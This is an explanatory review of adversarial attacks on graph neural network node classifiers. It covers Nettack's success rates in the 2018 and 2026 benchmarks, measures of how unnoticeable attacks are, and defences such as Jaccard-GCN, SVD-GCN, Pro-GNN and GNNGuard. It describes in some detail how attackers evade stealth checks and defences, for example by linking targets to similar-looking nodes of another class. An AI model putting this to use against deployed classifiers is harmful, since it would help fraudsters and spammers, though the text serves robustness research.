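Gosch and colleagues also ran Nettack with and without the degree test. This required graphs with a power-law degree distribution, so they used a different generator, in which each new node forms two links and is more likely to link to well-connected nodes and nodes of its own class. They tried fixed budgets of one to four changes, as well as budgets equal to the target node's degree and to that degree plus two.

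In plots for 1,000-node graphs, the test made almost no difference to over-robustness at any of these budgets, which fits the earlier finding that it rarely blocks a small attack. In one setting, a GCN at $K=0.1$ with a budget equal to the degree, over-robustness was higher with the test than without it. Even a stricter test on degrees would not obviously do better, because the best classifier's answer depends on the neighbours' classes, which can't be determined from degrees.

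### How far the result carries

What "true class" means depends on whether the class is a fact about the node itself or partly about its connections. In the simulated graphs, the attack changes the most likely class given the altered data, and the best classifier treats every link as real. This is the right way to judge the hijacked account, because its links reflect what it now does. But a paper about neural networks is still about neural networks after someone falsifies its citations. Someone who read it would call the model's new answer an error, though no classifier that trusts the links could be expected to avoid it.

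The setting also differs from Nettack's, because Gosch and colleagues studied evasion in the inductive setting, with newly added nodes as targets. The 99.4% figure does not depend on whether the attack comes before or after training, since the best classifier uses only the altered graph. The over-robustness figures do depend on this, because a poisoned model trains on the altered links and may respond to them differently. The best classifier in these experiments was also given the class of every other node. With only 10% of the labels available, as in Nettack's experiments, a link to an unlabelled node would be weaker evidence, and changing the most likely class would probably take more links.

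Nobody knows the best possible classifier for a real citation network, so the evidence there is indirect. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues kept linking papers to one other class, choosing partners with similar features, until a GCN changed its prediction. Papers that started with a single link took a median of more than ten added links. With only 20 labelled papers per class for training, the average for such papers was above 40 on all four citation networks they tried, counting links to whichever class was hardest to push the paper towards. Adding label propagation reduced these numbers considerably and left accuracy about the same.

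If a paper has one genuine link and 40 links to another topic, it seems the GCN's prediction should have changed. But the researchers only conjecture that over-robustness explains the most stable predictions. If the paper's words clearly identify its topic, the unchanged prediction may be correct.

Adversarial examples on graphs still exist, because a budget that allows changes to a node's true class also allows perturbations that leave the class unchanged and still make the model fail. This is easiest to see at small budgets. In the simulated graphs, a single change altered the true class of at most about 15% of targets. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one change by Nettack made a retrained GCN misclassify about a third of the targets on Cora. The comparison is rough because the graphs are different, but it suggests that many of those misclassifications are real errors. Errors at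 a budget of degree plus two are much harder to interpret.

Comparisons between models are also more reliable than the absolute numbers. Under strong attacks, the ranking by ordinary robustness was consistent with the ranking that accounts for changed classes, and under Nettack the order changed only among models that were already close. Weak attacks were misleading. Under DICE, which in this study linked targets to random nodes of a different class, label propagation looked like the least robust method by a wide margin, but after correction for changed classes it was the most robust for $K\le0.5$. A strong attack and a simple budget are therefore enough to compare the robustness of two models, but not to measure how often a model "fails".

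Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node, robustness and accuracy don't conflict when the definition of robustness allows for changes in the node's true class. The best classifier then has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. Robustness in the ordinary sense, which ignores such changes, does conflict with accuracy. At $K=1.0$, a model that never changed its answer within three link changes would be wrong on 47% of the graphs with exactly three changes.

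### Other measures of stealth

Researchers have proposed other properties for an attacker to preserve, some meant to replace the degree distribution and some to supplement it.

**Degree assortativity** is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link. It is positive when well-connected nodes tend to link to each other. Li and colleagues, who introduced the SGA attack, proposed measuring how much an attack changes assortativity relative to its original value, averaged over many targets, which gives a single number for the whole graph. Nettack's direct attacks changed assortativity by 0.14% on Cora and 3.2% on CiteSeer. A gradient attack based on the one by Dai and colleagues changed it more, by 0.29% and 7.9%, but did less damage, leaving 32.6% of GCN targets on Cora correctly classified, compared with 2.4% for Nettack.

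Assortativity, like the degree distribution, can stay the same while an attack changes which classes are linked. Gosch and colleagues adapt the edge swap by choosing two links whose endpoints have matching degrees, for example two links that each join a one-link node to a two-link node. Swapping the partners preserves the degrees and the correlation between them, so assortativity does not change, but the swap can still replace two same-class links with mixed ones. Li and colleagues calculated assortativity only after an attack had finished. They considered it too computationally demanding, in its existing form, to use as a constraint during the search, and they did not propose a limit.

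**Node-centred homophily** comes closer to what matters, because it involves the neighbours' content. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* defines it for node $u$ as

$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}X_j\Big),$$

the similarity between a node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. It uses features because an attacker doesn't know all the labels. The score itself is local, but the proposed constraint limits how far the distribution of scores across the whole graph may shift.

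The measure was built for injection attacks, where the attacker adds fake nodes and designs their features. Optimising those features makes the fake nodes less and less similar to their targets, and the plots show a clear group of outliers that the original graph doesn't have. Adding or deleting links between existing nodes shifts the distribution only slightly, so the measure does little to constrain Nettack-style attacks.

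A test on the whole graph can miss an attack on one node partly because of the graph's size. Suppose a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level compares the homophily scores of 2,810 papers before and after an attack. To detect a change, it would need the scores of about 100 papers to cross the same point in the same direction. Adding seven links to a paper with five neighbours affects the scores of around 50 papers, most of them very slightly. The target's own score could therefore fall to zero without being detected.

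Checking the target's homophily score directly would solve the problem of scale, but it would not ensure that the target's true class is unchanged. An attacker can defeat this check by linking the target to similar-looking nodes of the other class. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that a large enough graph will almost always contain enough such nodes to change the most likely class of a target with few links before its homophily score changes much.

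There is also no simple way to enforce the constraint one link at a time, as Nettack does with degrees. In an injection attack, rejecting every link that breaks the limit could mean rejecting all of them. The 2022 paper instead adds a reward for homophily to the attacker's objective. Homophily has stayed in use as a check on stealth, mostly in this softer form:

- *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) compares the distributions of node similarity before and after injection on Cora and a version of CiteSeer. It finds the 2022 method less effective when features are discrete, such as the presence or absence of words, and reports that its own attack keeps the distribution close to the original for both kinds of feature.
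- *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) attacks graphs whose nodes carry text, and defines stealth by the change in each node's degree and homophily score. These are local quantities, but the evidence is a pair of graph-wide distributions that almost coincide, apart from small differences in the tails.
- *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents an attack on links and text together and derives an upper bound on the change in the graph's overall homophily, which it calls a formal guarantee of stealth. The bound is small because the attacker's budget is small. It therefore adds little to the budget, and it doesn't cover what happens to the homophily of one target.

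Inspecting homophily may not work against every injected node. He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Devil's Hand*, studied systems where users protect their privacy by adding random noise to their data before sending it to a server. Their attacker registers fake users, connects one to each target and sends extreme values that the noise could have produced. The defences they tried, including homophily analysis, had limited effect.

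*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, discussed earlier for its tests on degrees, clustering and homophily, proposes a newer measure, HideNSeek, that scores individual links. It trains a model, LEO, to distinguish links in the altered graph from random pairs of unlinked nodes. Since some of the training links are fake, LEO drops the least plausible ones in each round of training. HideNSeek then measures how well LEO's scores separate original links from added ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

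The table uses the same scale to compare how well four clues expose the links that Metattack adds with a budget of 10% of the edges. The rows for degrees and homophily come from simple regressions on the properties that the older tests use.

| Clue | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of the two nodes | 0.549 | 0.461 | 0.646 |
| Homophily of the two nodes | 0.682 | 0.649 | 0.763 |
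| Similarity of their features | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.791 |
| LEO | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.856 |

Degrees barely help identify the fake links on Cora and CiteSeer, and this is more direct evidence against the degree distribution than any of the graph-wide tests. Degrees work better against an attack that deliberately links poorly connected nodes (0.880 on Cora), so the result depends on how the attacker chooses which nodes to link.

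HideNSeek judges each link separately and responds when an attacker has added only 2% of the edges, a level at which the older measures stay near zero in most cases. But it measures whether a link looks out of place, not whether the target's class has changed. None of the five attacks in its evaluation is designed to link the target to nodes that resemble it but belong to another class. In the simulated graphs, links of this kind changed the true class least noticeably.

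## How often does the attack succeed against ordinary classifiers?

Nettack almost always succeeds with the budget that Zügner and colleagues used in 2018, cutting a GCN's accuracy on the target papers from 90% to 1%. It succeeds less often with a much smaller budget. In a 2026 benchmark, changing one edge made a GCN misclassify about a third of the targets, and changing five raised that to about 60%. Most of the failed attacks are on targets with many links.

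### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues attacked papers in Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and blogs in PolBlogs, which has 1,222 nodes and 16,714 links. In each of five random splits of the labels, they chose 40 targets from the nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 with the highest classification margin, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two, and they trained the real model on the altered graph ten times per attack.

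They compared Nettack with the gradient attack described earlier and with a random attack, which links the target to random nodes of other classes. They also tested whether the changes would fool two models less similar to the surrogate than a GCN is. One was Column Network, an earlier neural network that also passes information between neighbours. The other was DeepWalk, which ignores node features and learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks on the graph. A logistic regression then predicts the class from those numbers.

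The table gives the share of targets that each model still classified correctly.

| Graph | Model | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient, direct | Random, direct | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
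| CiteSeer | Column Network | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The clean figures are below 1 because the targets were chosen using the surrogate, which classified a quarter of them correctly by only a narrow margin. A separately trained GCN misclassifies some of those even without an attack.

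The "No attack" column probably contains a mistake. The conference poster by Zügner and colleagues has the same numbers, but with the clean figures for Column Network and DeepWalk swapped. The swap hardly matters on the two citation networks. On PolBlogs, the paper's figures would mean that the influencer attack raised DeepWalk's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.91, which makes no sense for an attack. In the poster, DeepWalk goes from 0.92 to 0.91 and Column Network from 0.63 to 0.62, so the influencer attack did almost nothing to either. I would trust the poster, which also makes the damage to Column Network on PolBlogs much smaller (0.63 to 0.47 under the direct attack).

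The direct attack transfers very well to DeepWalk, even though the surrogate is a linear GCN and DeepWalk has no graph convolutions. Column Network is more robust but still misclassifies four out of five targets on the citation networks. Since DeepWalk can't use features, the attacks on it changed only edges. The paper makes this exception only for DeepWalk, so the GCN and Column Network figures probably include some changed words and don't measure structural attacks alone.

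On the citation networks, Nettack was only slightly better than the gradient attack against a GCN. The random attack is a more useful comparison because it shows how much of the damage comes from access to the target's links alone. On Cora-ML, adding random links from the target to other classes cut the GCN's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.61, while Nettack's carefully chosen edges cut it to 0.67 in an influencer attack. On PolBlogs, where the average blog has about 27 links and the typical budget is therefore about 29 changes, random insertions even beat the gradient attack.

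### Attackers who see only part of the graph

In the limited-knowledge test mentioned earlier, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only a piece of Cora-ML around the target. They added the target's neighbours first, then the nodes two steps away, and so on until the piece reached the size they wanted. Nettack trained its surrogate and chose its changes on this piece. The researchers then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on the modified graph.

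When the attacker could see only 10% of the graph, about 280 papers, the direct attack still worked but needed more changes than with the full graph. This suggests that hiding most of a network wouldn't protect a node whose own links the attacker can edit.

### How the target's degree matters

The 2018 paper also breaks the direct attack down by the number of links the target has:

| Target's links | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
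|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct after the attack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

Well-connected nodes look only slightly harder to attack, but the budget grows with the degree, so a target with 100 links gets 102 changes. The table shows that Nettack can overwhelm a well-connected node when it may make as many changes as the node has links. It doesn't show how well the attack would work with only a handful of changes, which may be the more realistic case. Adding 100 fake links to one account takes much more work than adding three, and is more likely to attract attention.

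### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues used fixed budgets of one to five changes, regardless of the target's degree. Their benchmark covers seven attacks, four ordinary networks, nine defended ones and six graphs. The graphs are the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and OGB-arXiv, which has 169,343 papers, and the heterophilic Wikipedia graphs Chameleon and Squirrel.

The study used 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them for tuning. For a GCN, the researchers tried 2,187 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, on each split of the data and kept the one with the best validation results on the clean graph. They also tuned the attackers' surrogates. They argue that anyone who deploys a classifier tunes it first, so testing an attack on an untuned model reveals little about how well it would work in practice.

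For each split, they picked 50 targets that the tuned model had classified correctly: 10 with the highest degree, 10 with the lowest degree, 10 with the highest margin, 10 with the lowest margin, and 10 at random. Each percentage for the five smaller graphs is an average over 750 attacked targets, from five splits with three runs each. For OGB-arXiv, they used a single split.

These are the shares of targets that a GCN misclassified after Nettack had changed the graph and the GCN had retrained:

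| Graph | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33.5% | 51.9% | 58.7% | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| CiteSeer | 36.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| PubMed | 34.1% | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

The second edge change raises Nettack's success rate substantially, but the fifth adds almost nothing. The easy targets appear to be misclassified after two or three changes, and a few more won't change the classifier's prediction for the remaining nodes.

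GraphSAGE, which learns how to combine a sample of each node's neighbours, was the most resilient of the four ordinary classifiers. Nettack's poisoning fooled it on 48.0% of targets on average over the three citation networks and all five budgets, against 53–57% for the other three classifiers. But this lead comes mostly from PubMed. On Cora with five changes, GraphSAGE misclassified 70.9% of its targets, more than the GCN did.

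Nettack didn't finish in time on OGB-arXiv, so SGA is the best guide to how vulnerable the models are there. It made a retrained GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets with one change and 58.7% with five. These rates are close to Nettack's on the small graphs, so the larger graph gave these targets no obvious protection.

### Targets with many links are hard to move

With no defence in place, the average misclassification rate for the highest-degree targets ranged from 5% to 28% across all seven attacks and the four ordinary networks. In a separate test where the attacks changed features, they succeeded on 94.9% of low-degree targets and 11.9% of high-degree ones.

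Ngo and colleagues also give success rates for individual degrees, averaged over the ordinary networks and three strong attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD) on models that were not retrained. They don't state the budget for these figures.

| Target's links | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, Cora | 88% | 79% | 61% | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Misclassified, CiteSeer | 84% | 71% | 47% | 31% | 35% | 1% |

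On Cora the rate goes back up to 47% at 12 links, but the standard deviations there are around 40 points, so I wouldn't draw any conclusions from the increase.

This pattern arises because a new link changes the GCN's weights much less for a paper with many links than for one with few. Averaging over many neighbours protects a node as long as the attacker can replace only a few of them.

Neither study covers the practical consequences in much detail. In a social network, the most important accounts often have many links, which makes them hard to attack by changing a few edges. New accounts, including a spammer's, have few links. A spammer who wants the model to misclassify his own new account controls all its links and is attacking the kind of node where the attack works best.

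### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared directly

It would be a mistake to conclude from 99% in 2018 and 33.5% in 2026 that GCNs have become more robust. The experiments differ in at least five ways:

- **Budget.** A paper with five links faced seven changes in 2018 and between one and five in 2026. For a paper with 50 links the gap is 52 against five.
- **Targets.** In 2018 there was no quota for well-connected nodes. In 2026 a fifth of the targets were the ten best-connected nodes in the test set.
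- **Tuning.** The 2026 models went through a long search for good settings, and the 2018 paper doesn't describe one.
- **What counts as an error.** The 2026 figures start from targets that the attacked model itself had classified correctly. In 2018 the surrogate had classified them correctly, and the GCN already got 10% of them wrong on the clean graph.
- **Data and type of change.** Cora-ML and Cora are different versions of the same kind of network (2,810 papers against 2,708). The main 2026 results also involve edges only.

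Ngo and colleagues measured the effect of two of these choices. Picking targets by degree instead of at random lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 15.0 points on PubMed. Tuning the models changed the rates by 5.2 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −16.4 to +19.1 points. On Cora and CiteSeer, the tuned models were usually easier to fool, which is evidence against the idea that earlier studies exaggerated the problem by attacking badly trained models. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made the model more robust.

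They conclude that evaluations that ignore degree systematically overstate how effective attacks are. That seems too strong to me. The ten best-connected papers are fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 2,170 test papers in Cora but 20% of the targets, so by the same logic the benchmark's average understates the risk to a typical node. The ten lowest-degree targets have the opposite effect. Neither study's average is the success rate for a randomly chosen node, so the breakdown by degree is more informative.

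Some of their criticism of the 2018 study is fair, because the study reports no standard deviations and its splits aren't public. They also say that it tested only a GCN and neglected high-degree nodes, but it covered Column Network and DeepWalk as well and gives separate results for high-degree nodes.

Both studies found that nodes with few links were usually misclassified. In the 2018 study, nodes with one to five links were nearly always misclassified. In the 2026 study, nodes with one to three links were misclassified 71–88% of the time.

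### Graphs where linked nodes usually differ

Nettack rarely succeeds on the two heterophilic graphs, even with a larger budget. Against a retrained GCN, its success rate on Squirrel was 2.8% with one change and 2.3% with five. On Chameleon, it rose only from 7.9% to 8.4%.

The GCN isn't robust on these graphs, however. With a single change, FGA, the gradient attack that did best there, caused errors on 63.9% of targets on Squirrel and 66.4% on Chameleon, so testing a classifier on Squirrel with Nettack alone would be badly misleading. Averaged over all seven attacks and the ordinary networks, one change caused more errors on heterophilic graphs than on homophilic ones (34.0% against 27.8%), while five changes caused fewer (46.9% against 52.2%).

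### A baseline that barely tries

As a sanity check, Ngo and colleagues added their own attack, L¹D-RND, which uses no surrogate and no labels. For each change, it flips a coin to decide whether to add or delete a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that aren't linked to the target and links the target to the best-connected node in the sample. To delete one, it draws a random sample of the target's neighbours and removes the link to the one with the largest features, counting the features of that neighbour's own neighbours as well. Attacking 50 targets on Cora with one change each takes L¹D-RND 0.17 seconds and Nettack about 20 seconds.

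Against ordinary models on citation networks, the attack is the weakest of the seven. It made a retrained GCN misclassify 15.5% of targets on Cora with one change and 34.7% with five, around half of Nettack's rates. This may be partly because it links targets to hubs, which carry little weight in a GCN.

On heterophilic graphs, L¹D-RND had the second-best average rank (2.33, behind FGA). With five changes, it fooled a GCN on 71.5% of targets in Squirrel and 68.1% in Chameleon.

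GRAND, a defence that trains a model to give consistent answers on randomly altered copies of the data, did worse against the crude L¹D-RND attack than against Nettack. After retraining on Cora with one changed edge, it misclassified 36.8% of L¹D-RND's targets and 18.9% of Nettack's. L¹D-RND was the most effective attack in 26 of the 30 settings for GRAND on citation networks. Ngo and colleagues suspect that defences are designed for optimised attacks and generalise badly to changes that don't look like them. Testing GRAND only against Nettack would have made it look about twice as robust as it is.

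### How defended models did in the same benchmark

GNNGuard, which gives little or no weight to links between dissimilar nodes, was clearly the best defence on the citation networks. When Nettack made one change before training, GNNGuard misclassified 7.5% of targets on Cora, 6.0% on CiteSeer and 4.4% on PubMed, where the plain GCN misclassified about a third. With five changes, GNNGuard's rates rose to 28.4%, 22.5% and 15.7%.

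The other defences were much less convincing. The table gives misclassification rates averaged over the seven attacks, the citation networks, and both poisoning and evasion. The second column lists the part of the process that each defence alters.

| Defence | What it alters | 1 change | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of four ordinary networks) | – | 28% | 52% |
| RobustGCN | the network | 29% | 56% |
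| GCN-Jaccard | the graph | 25% | 51% |
| ElasticGNN | the network | 23% | 44% |
| GCORN | training | 21% | 35% |
| GRAND | training | 20% | 41% |
| GARNET | the graph | 19% | 45% |
| RUNG | the network | 19% | 33% |
| GNNGuard | the network | 5% | 18% |

RobustGCN was no better than having no defence, and GCN-Jaccard was barely better. The rows for GCORN and RUNG aren't strictly comparable with the rest because they leave out PubMed, where both were too slow to finish. I left out the ninth defence, NoisyGNN, because two attacks score exactly zero against it on PubMed at every budget, which looks more like a failed run than perfect robustness. On Cora, NoisyGNN misclassified 73.6% of targets after five changes by Nettack, ten points more than the undefended GCN.

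Nettack remained the strongest attack overall against the defences on citation networks, with an average rank of 2.09. But in these tests it chose its changes without taking any defence into account, so the figures measure how GNNGuard performs against an attacker who is unaware of it.

On heterophilic graphs, the defended models have very low misclassification rates, but some of these mean very little. On Chameleon, GNNGuard's rate was zero for every attack and every budget because it had removed all the edges, so changing them could not fool it. The benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so this zero doesn't measure the model's accuracy either. Ngo and colleagues interpret such numbers inconsistently. They write that defences are more effective on heterophilic graphs, but they also describe GRAND as deteriorating there because its misclassification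 rate under evasion fell from 19.1% to 3.3%. That fall means that fewer attacks succeeded. Judging how well the model classifies nodes on those graphs requires its clean accuracy.

### Classifiers that read the text with a language model

All the models so far use simple features, such as which words occur in an abstract. Many newer systems use a language model to turn each abstract or product description into a list of numbers that captures more of its meaning, and then give those numbers to the graph network.

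Ma and colleagues tested whether this helps against poisoning. They combined eight ways of producing text features with three graph networks (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour), for a total of 24 classifiers. Some of the eight take features directly from a large language model such as LLaMA, and others take them from a smaller model fine-tuned on the texts. A third kind first uses a large model to write something about each text. In TAPE, for example, GPT-3.5 predicts the label and explains its prediction, and a smaller model turns the original text and the explanation into features.

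Ma and colleagues attacked these classifiers in the gray-box setting. They used six structural poisoning attacks, some aimed at single nodes and some at overall accuracy, and three attacks that altered the text by character, word or sentence. They measured accuracy and its relative drop, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as a 10% drop.

The classifiers with language-model features kept higher accuracy, and lost a smaller share of it, than the same kind of network with simple word features. The advantage was largest when the attacker changed many edges.

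The language models may have seen the correct topics during training, because Cora and PubMed are old and public, and their papers and topics are probably in the training text of any large model. Ma and colleagues therefore included a newer dataset of papers, Tape-arxiv23, which was released after many of the language models. They found no systematic link between possible leakage and robustness. They attribute the gain in robustness to better features, which carry more information about a node's class and its place in the graph.

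That explanation fits the simulated graphs of Gosch and colleagues, where links could easily change a node's most likely class when its features were vague, but rarely when they were clear. A model that can identify a paper's topic from its abstract relies less on the paper's neighbours. But the baseline was weak, so the result doesn't show how these classifiers would compare with GNNGuard. An attacker can also change the text, and when Ma and colleagues combined structural and textual changes in one attack, it did more damage than either kind alone.

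## How do the main defences try to stop it?

Most early defences look for traces of Nettack in a graph, then delete or weaken the links that show them. Others change how the model averages over neighbours or how it trains. The designers of these defences nearly always tested them against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Later attacks designed against these defences removed much of the protection, so the original test results are now mainly of historical interest.

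### The traces Nettack leaves

Nettack mostly adds links, and the new neighbours usually have little in common with the target. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a Cora-ML paper that had three links. Nettack deleted the target's link to a paper with overlapping vocabulary and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

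In another test, Nettack made a GCN misclassify a paper with a probability of 0.998. Wu and colleagues then let the GCN learn a weight for every link as it trained on the altered graph. The GCN classified the paper correctly again, with a probability of 0.912. Most links between papers with no words in common got low weights.

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, found a trace in the adjacency matrix as a whole. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of layers,

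$$A=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,$$

ordered by their strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest layers describe broad patterns, such as large groups of papers that cite each other. The weak layers hold details, such as the links of a single paper.

A direct attack changes only the target's row and column of the adjacency matrix. With $n$ changes, the difference between the old and new matrices has two non-zero singular values, both equal to $\sqrt n$. For a target with five links and the usual budget of seven changes, that is about 2.6, which is small compared with the graph's largest singular values. Entezari and colleagues plotted the singular values before and after attacks and found that the large ones barely moved while the small ones changed, so they call Nettack a high-rank attack. Other researchers say that it changes the graph's high frequencies.

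### Jaccard-GCN: deleting links between dissimilar papers

Wu and colleagues turned the first trace into a filter that runs once, before training. For two papers $u$ and $v$, it computes the Jaccard similarity

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the words that occur in both papers and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that occur in only one. Suppose one abstract contains "graph", "neural", "network" and "training", and another contains "neural", "network" and "image". They share two of five distinct words, so $J=0.4$ and the link stays. A third abstract with "gene", "protein" and "cell" shares nothing with the first, so $J=0$ and the filter deletes any link between them. An ordinary GCN then trains on the remaining links.

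In their experiments, Wu and colleagues deleted only links with a similarity of exactly zero. This rule is very lenient, because even a single shared word is enough to keep a link. If two abstracts contain 50 vocabulary words each and have only one in common, their similarity is about 0.01. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, later tuned the cut-off between 0.01 and 0.1. A much higher cut-off could remove genuine links, such as the one that Nettack deleted in the example above, which had a similarity of only 0.113.

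### SVD-GCN: keeping only the broad pattern

Entezari and colleagues discard the weak layers. They keep the $r$ strongest,

$$A_r=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,$$

do the same for the feature matrix, and train a GCN on the two approximations. Of the ranks they tried (5, 10, 15 and 50), 10 worked best.

They argue for a low rank because an attack with strength $\sqrt{d+2}$, where $d$ is the target's degree, should disappear if it is weaker than the last layer kept, which has strength $\sigma_r$. This protects targets with fewer than about $\sigma_r^2$ links. To estimate how many nodes have more, they fit a power law to the degrees, using the same formula for the exponent as Nettack. At rank 10, the estimated share of these nodes is 0.13% on CiteSeer, 0.19% on Cora-ML and 0.37% on PolBlogs.

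The argument would be exact only if the attack's changes did not overlap with the strong layers. A new link to a well-connected paper in a large research community overlaps with the layer that describes that community, so part of the link's effect can survive.

Entezari and colleagues also built LowBlow, an attack that shifts Nettack's changes into the strong layers. On CiteSeer, an undefended GCN classified 5% of targets correctly under LowBlow and the defended GCN classified 31% correctly, compared with 64% for the defended GCN under Nettack. But LowBlow failed Nettack's degree test. When they restricted it to edges that preserve the degree distribution, its changes moved back into the weak layers. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank and that their defence therefore stops them. The case for this defence, unlike the others, depends on the degree test limiting the attacker.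 The evidence is a plot for one way of building the attack, so it doesn't rule out other attacks that pass the test and survive the approximation.

### Pro-GNN: learning a cleaner graph

Pro-GNN, by Jin and colleagues, treats the links themselves as something to learn. It starts from the attacked matrix $A$ and looks for a matrix $S$ of link weights between 0 and 1 that minimises

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2+\gamma L,$$

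where $x_i$ is the feature list of node $i$ and $d_i$ is its degree in the learned graph. The first term keeps $S$ close to the graph it was given. The second is the sum of all link weights, so it favours graphs with few links. The third, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values and favours graphs with few strong layers. The fourth makes links between dissimilar nodes expensive, and $L$ is the GCN's usual training loss.

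Training alternates between the graph and the model:

1. Adjust $S$ by gradient descent on the terms that have a gradient.
2. Subtract a small constant from every singular value of $S$, and set any that fall below zero to zero.
3. Do the same to every entry of $S$.
4. Make $S$ symmetric and clip its entries to between 0 and 1.
5. Train the GCN on $S$ for a few steps, then return to step 1.

A fake link therefore loses weight gradually. On PubMed and PolBlogs, the links that Metattack added ended up with much smaller weights than the original ones. The nuclear norm helped more than any other single term. Cleaning the graph first and training the GCN afterwards worked well under heavy attacks but poorly under light ones, so Jin and colleagues did both together.

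### GNNGuard: weighting neighbours by similarity

Jaccard-GCN makes one decision per link before training. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed as an addition to any graph network, reconsiders every link in every layer. It measures the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current representations of two linked nodes and turns it into a weight

$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w}s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1},\qquad \alpha_{uu}=\frac1{N_u+1},$$

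where the sum runs over the neighbours of $u$ and $N_u$ counts those with non-zero similarity.

Suppose a paper has three genuine neighbours with similarities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28, and a fake one with 0.02. An equal average over the paper and its neighbours would give each a weight of 0.2. GNNGuard gives the genuine neighbours weights of 0.320, 0.240 and 0.224 and the fake one 0.016, while the paper's own weight stays at 0.2.

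GNNGuard then passes the link's weights in both directions, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, to a small learned function, and prunes the link by setting its weight to zero if the output is below a threshold. Finally, it mixes the result with the weight from the previous layer, because training can become unstable if many links vanish at once. Pruning helped more than mixing on OGB-arXiv, where a GCN under attack classified 23.5% of targets correctly without a defence, 35.0% with GNNGuard but no pruning, 40.5% with pruning but no mixing, and 42.5% with the full method.

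Zhang and Zitnik also tested how a network classified one paper on peer-to-peer networks that had four citations. After Nettack added four fake citations linking it to papers on artificial intelligence, a retrained network classified it under that topic. When trained on the same altered graph with GNNGuard, the network again classified the paper under internet technology.

### The protection the original papers reported

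The table gives the share of nodes that a GCN classified correctly under attack, first without the defence and then with it.

| Defence | Attack and budget | Cora or Cora-ML | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Nettack, direct, budget not stated | 2.5% → 60.0% | 2.5% → 77.5% |
| SVD-GCN | Nettack, direct, degree + 2, links and words | 1% → 59% | 2% → 64% |
| GNNGuard | Nettack, direct, budget equal to degree | 25.0% → 70.5% | 17.5% → 72.0% |
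| Pro-GNN | Metattack, 25% of all edges | 47.5% → 69.7% | 56.9% → 69.0% |

The first three rows cover 40 selected targets per test and the last covers every test node, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Zhang and Zitnik compared three of the defences under the same attack, and on Cora GNNGuard reached 70.5%, Jaccard-GCN 52.5% and SVD-GCN 47.5%. GNNGuard also came out ahead in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues.

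Zhang and Zitnik write that GNNGuard restores accuracy to roughly its level before the attack, but their comparison is doubtful. They chose targets that the model had classified correctly, so clean accuracy on those targets would be 100%. They report 82.6% on Cora, which suggests that the clean figures cover the whole test set. In one CiteSeer experiment, the defended model scored higher under attack (76.5%) than the undefended model did without an attack (71.8%).

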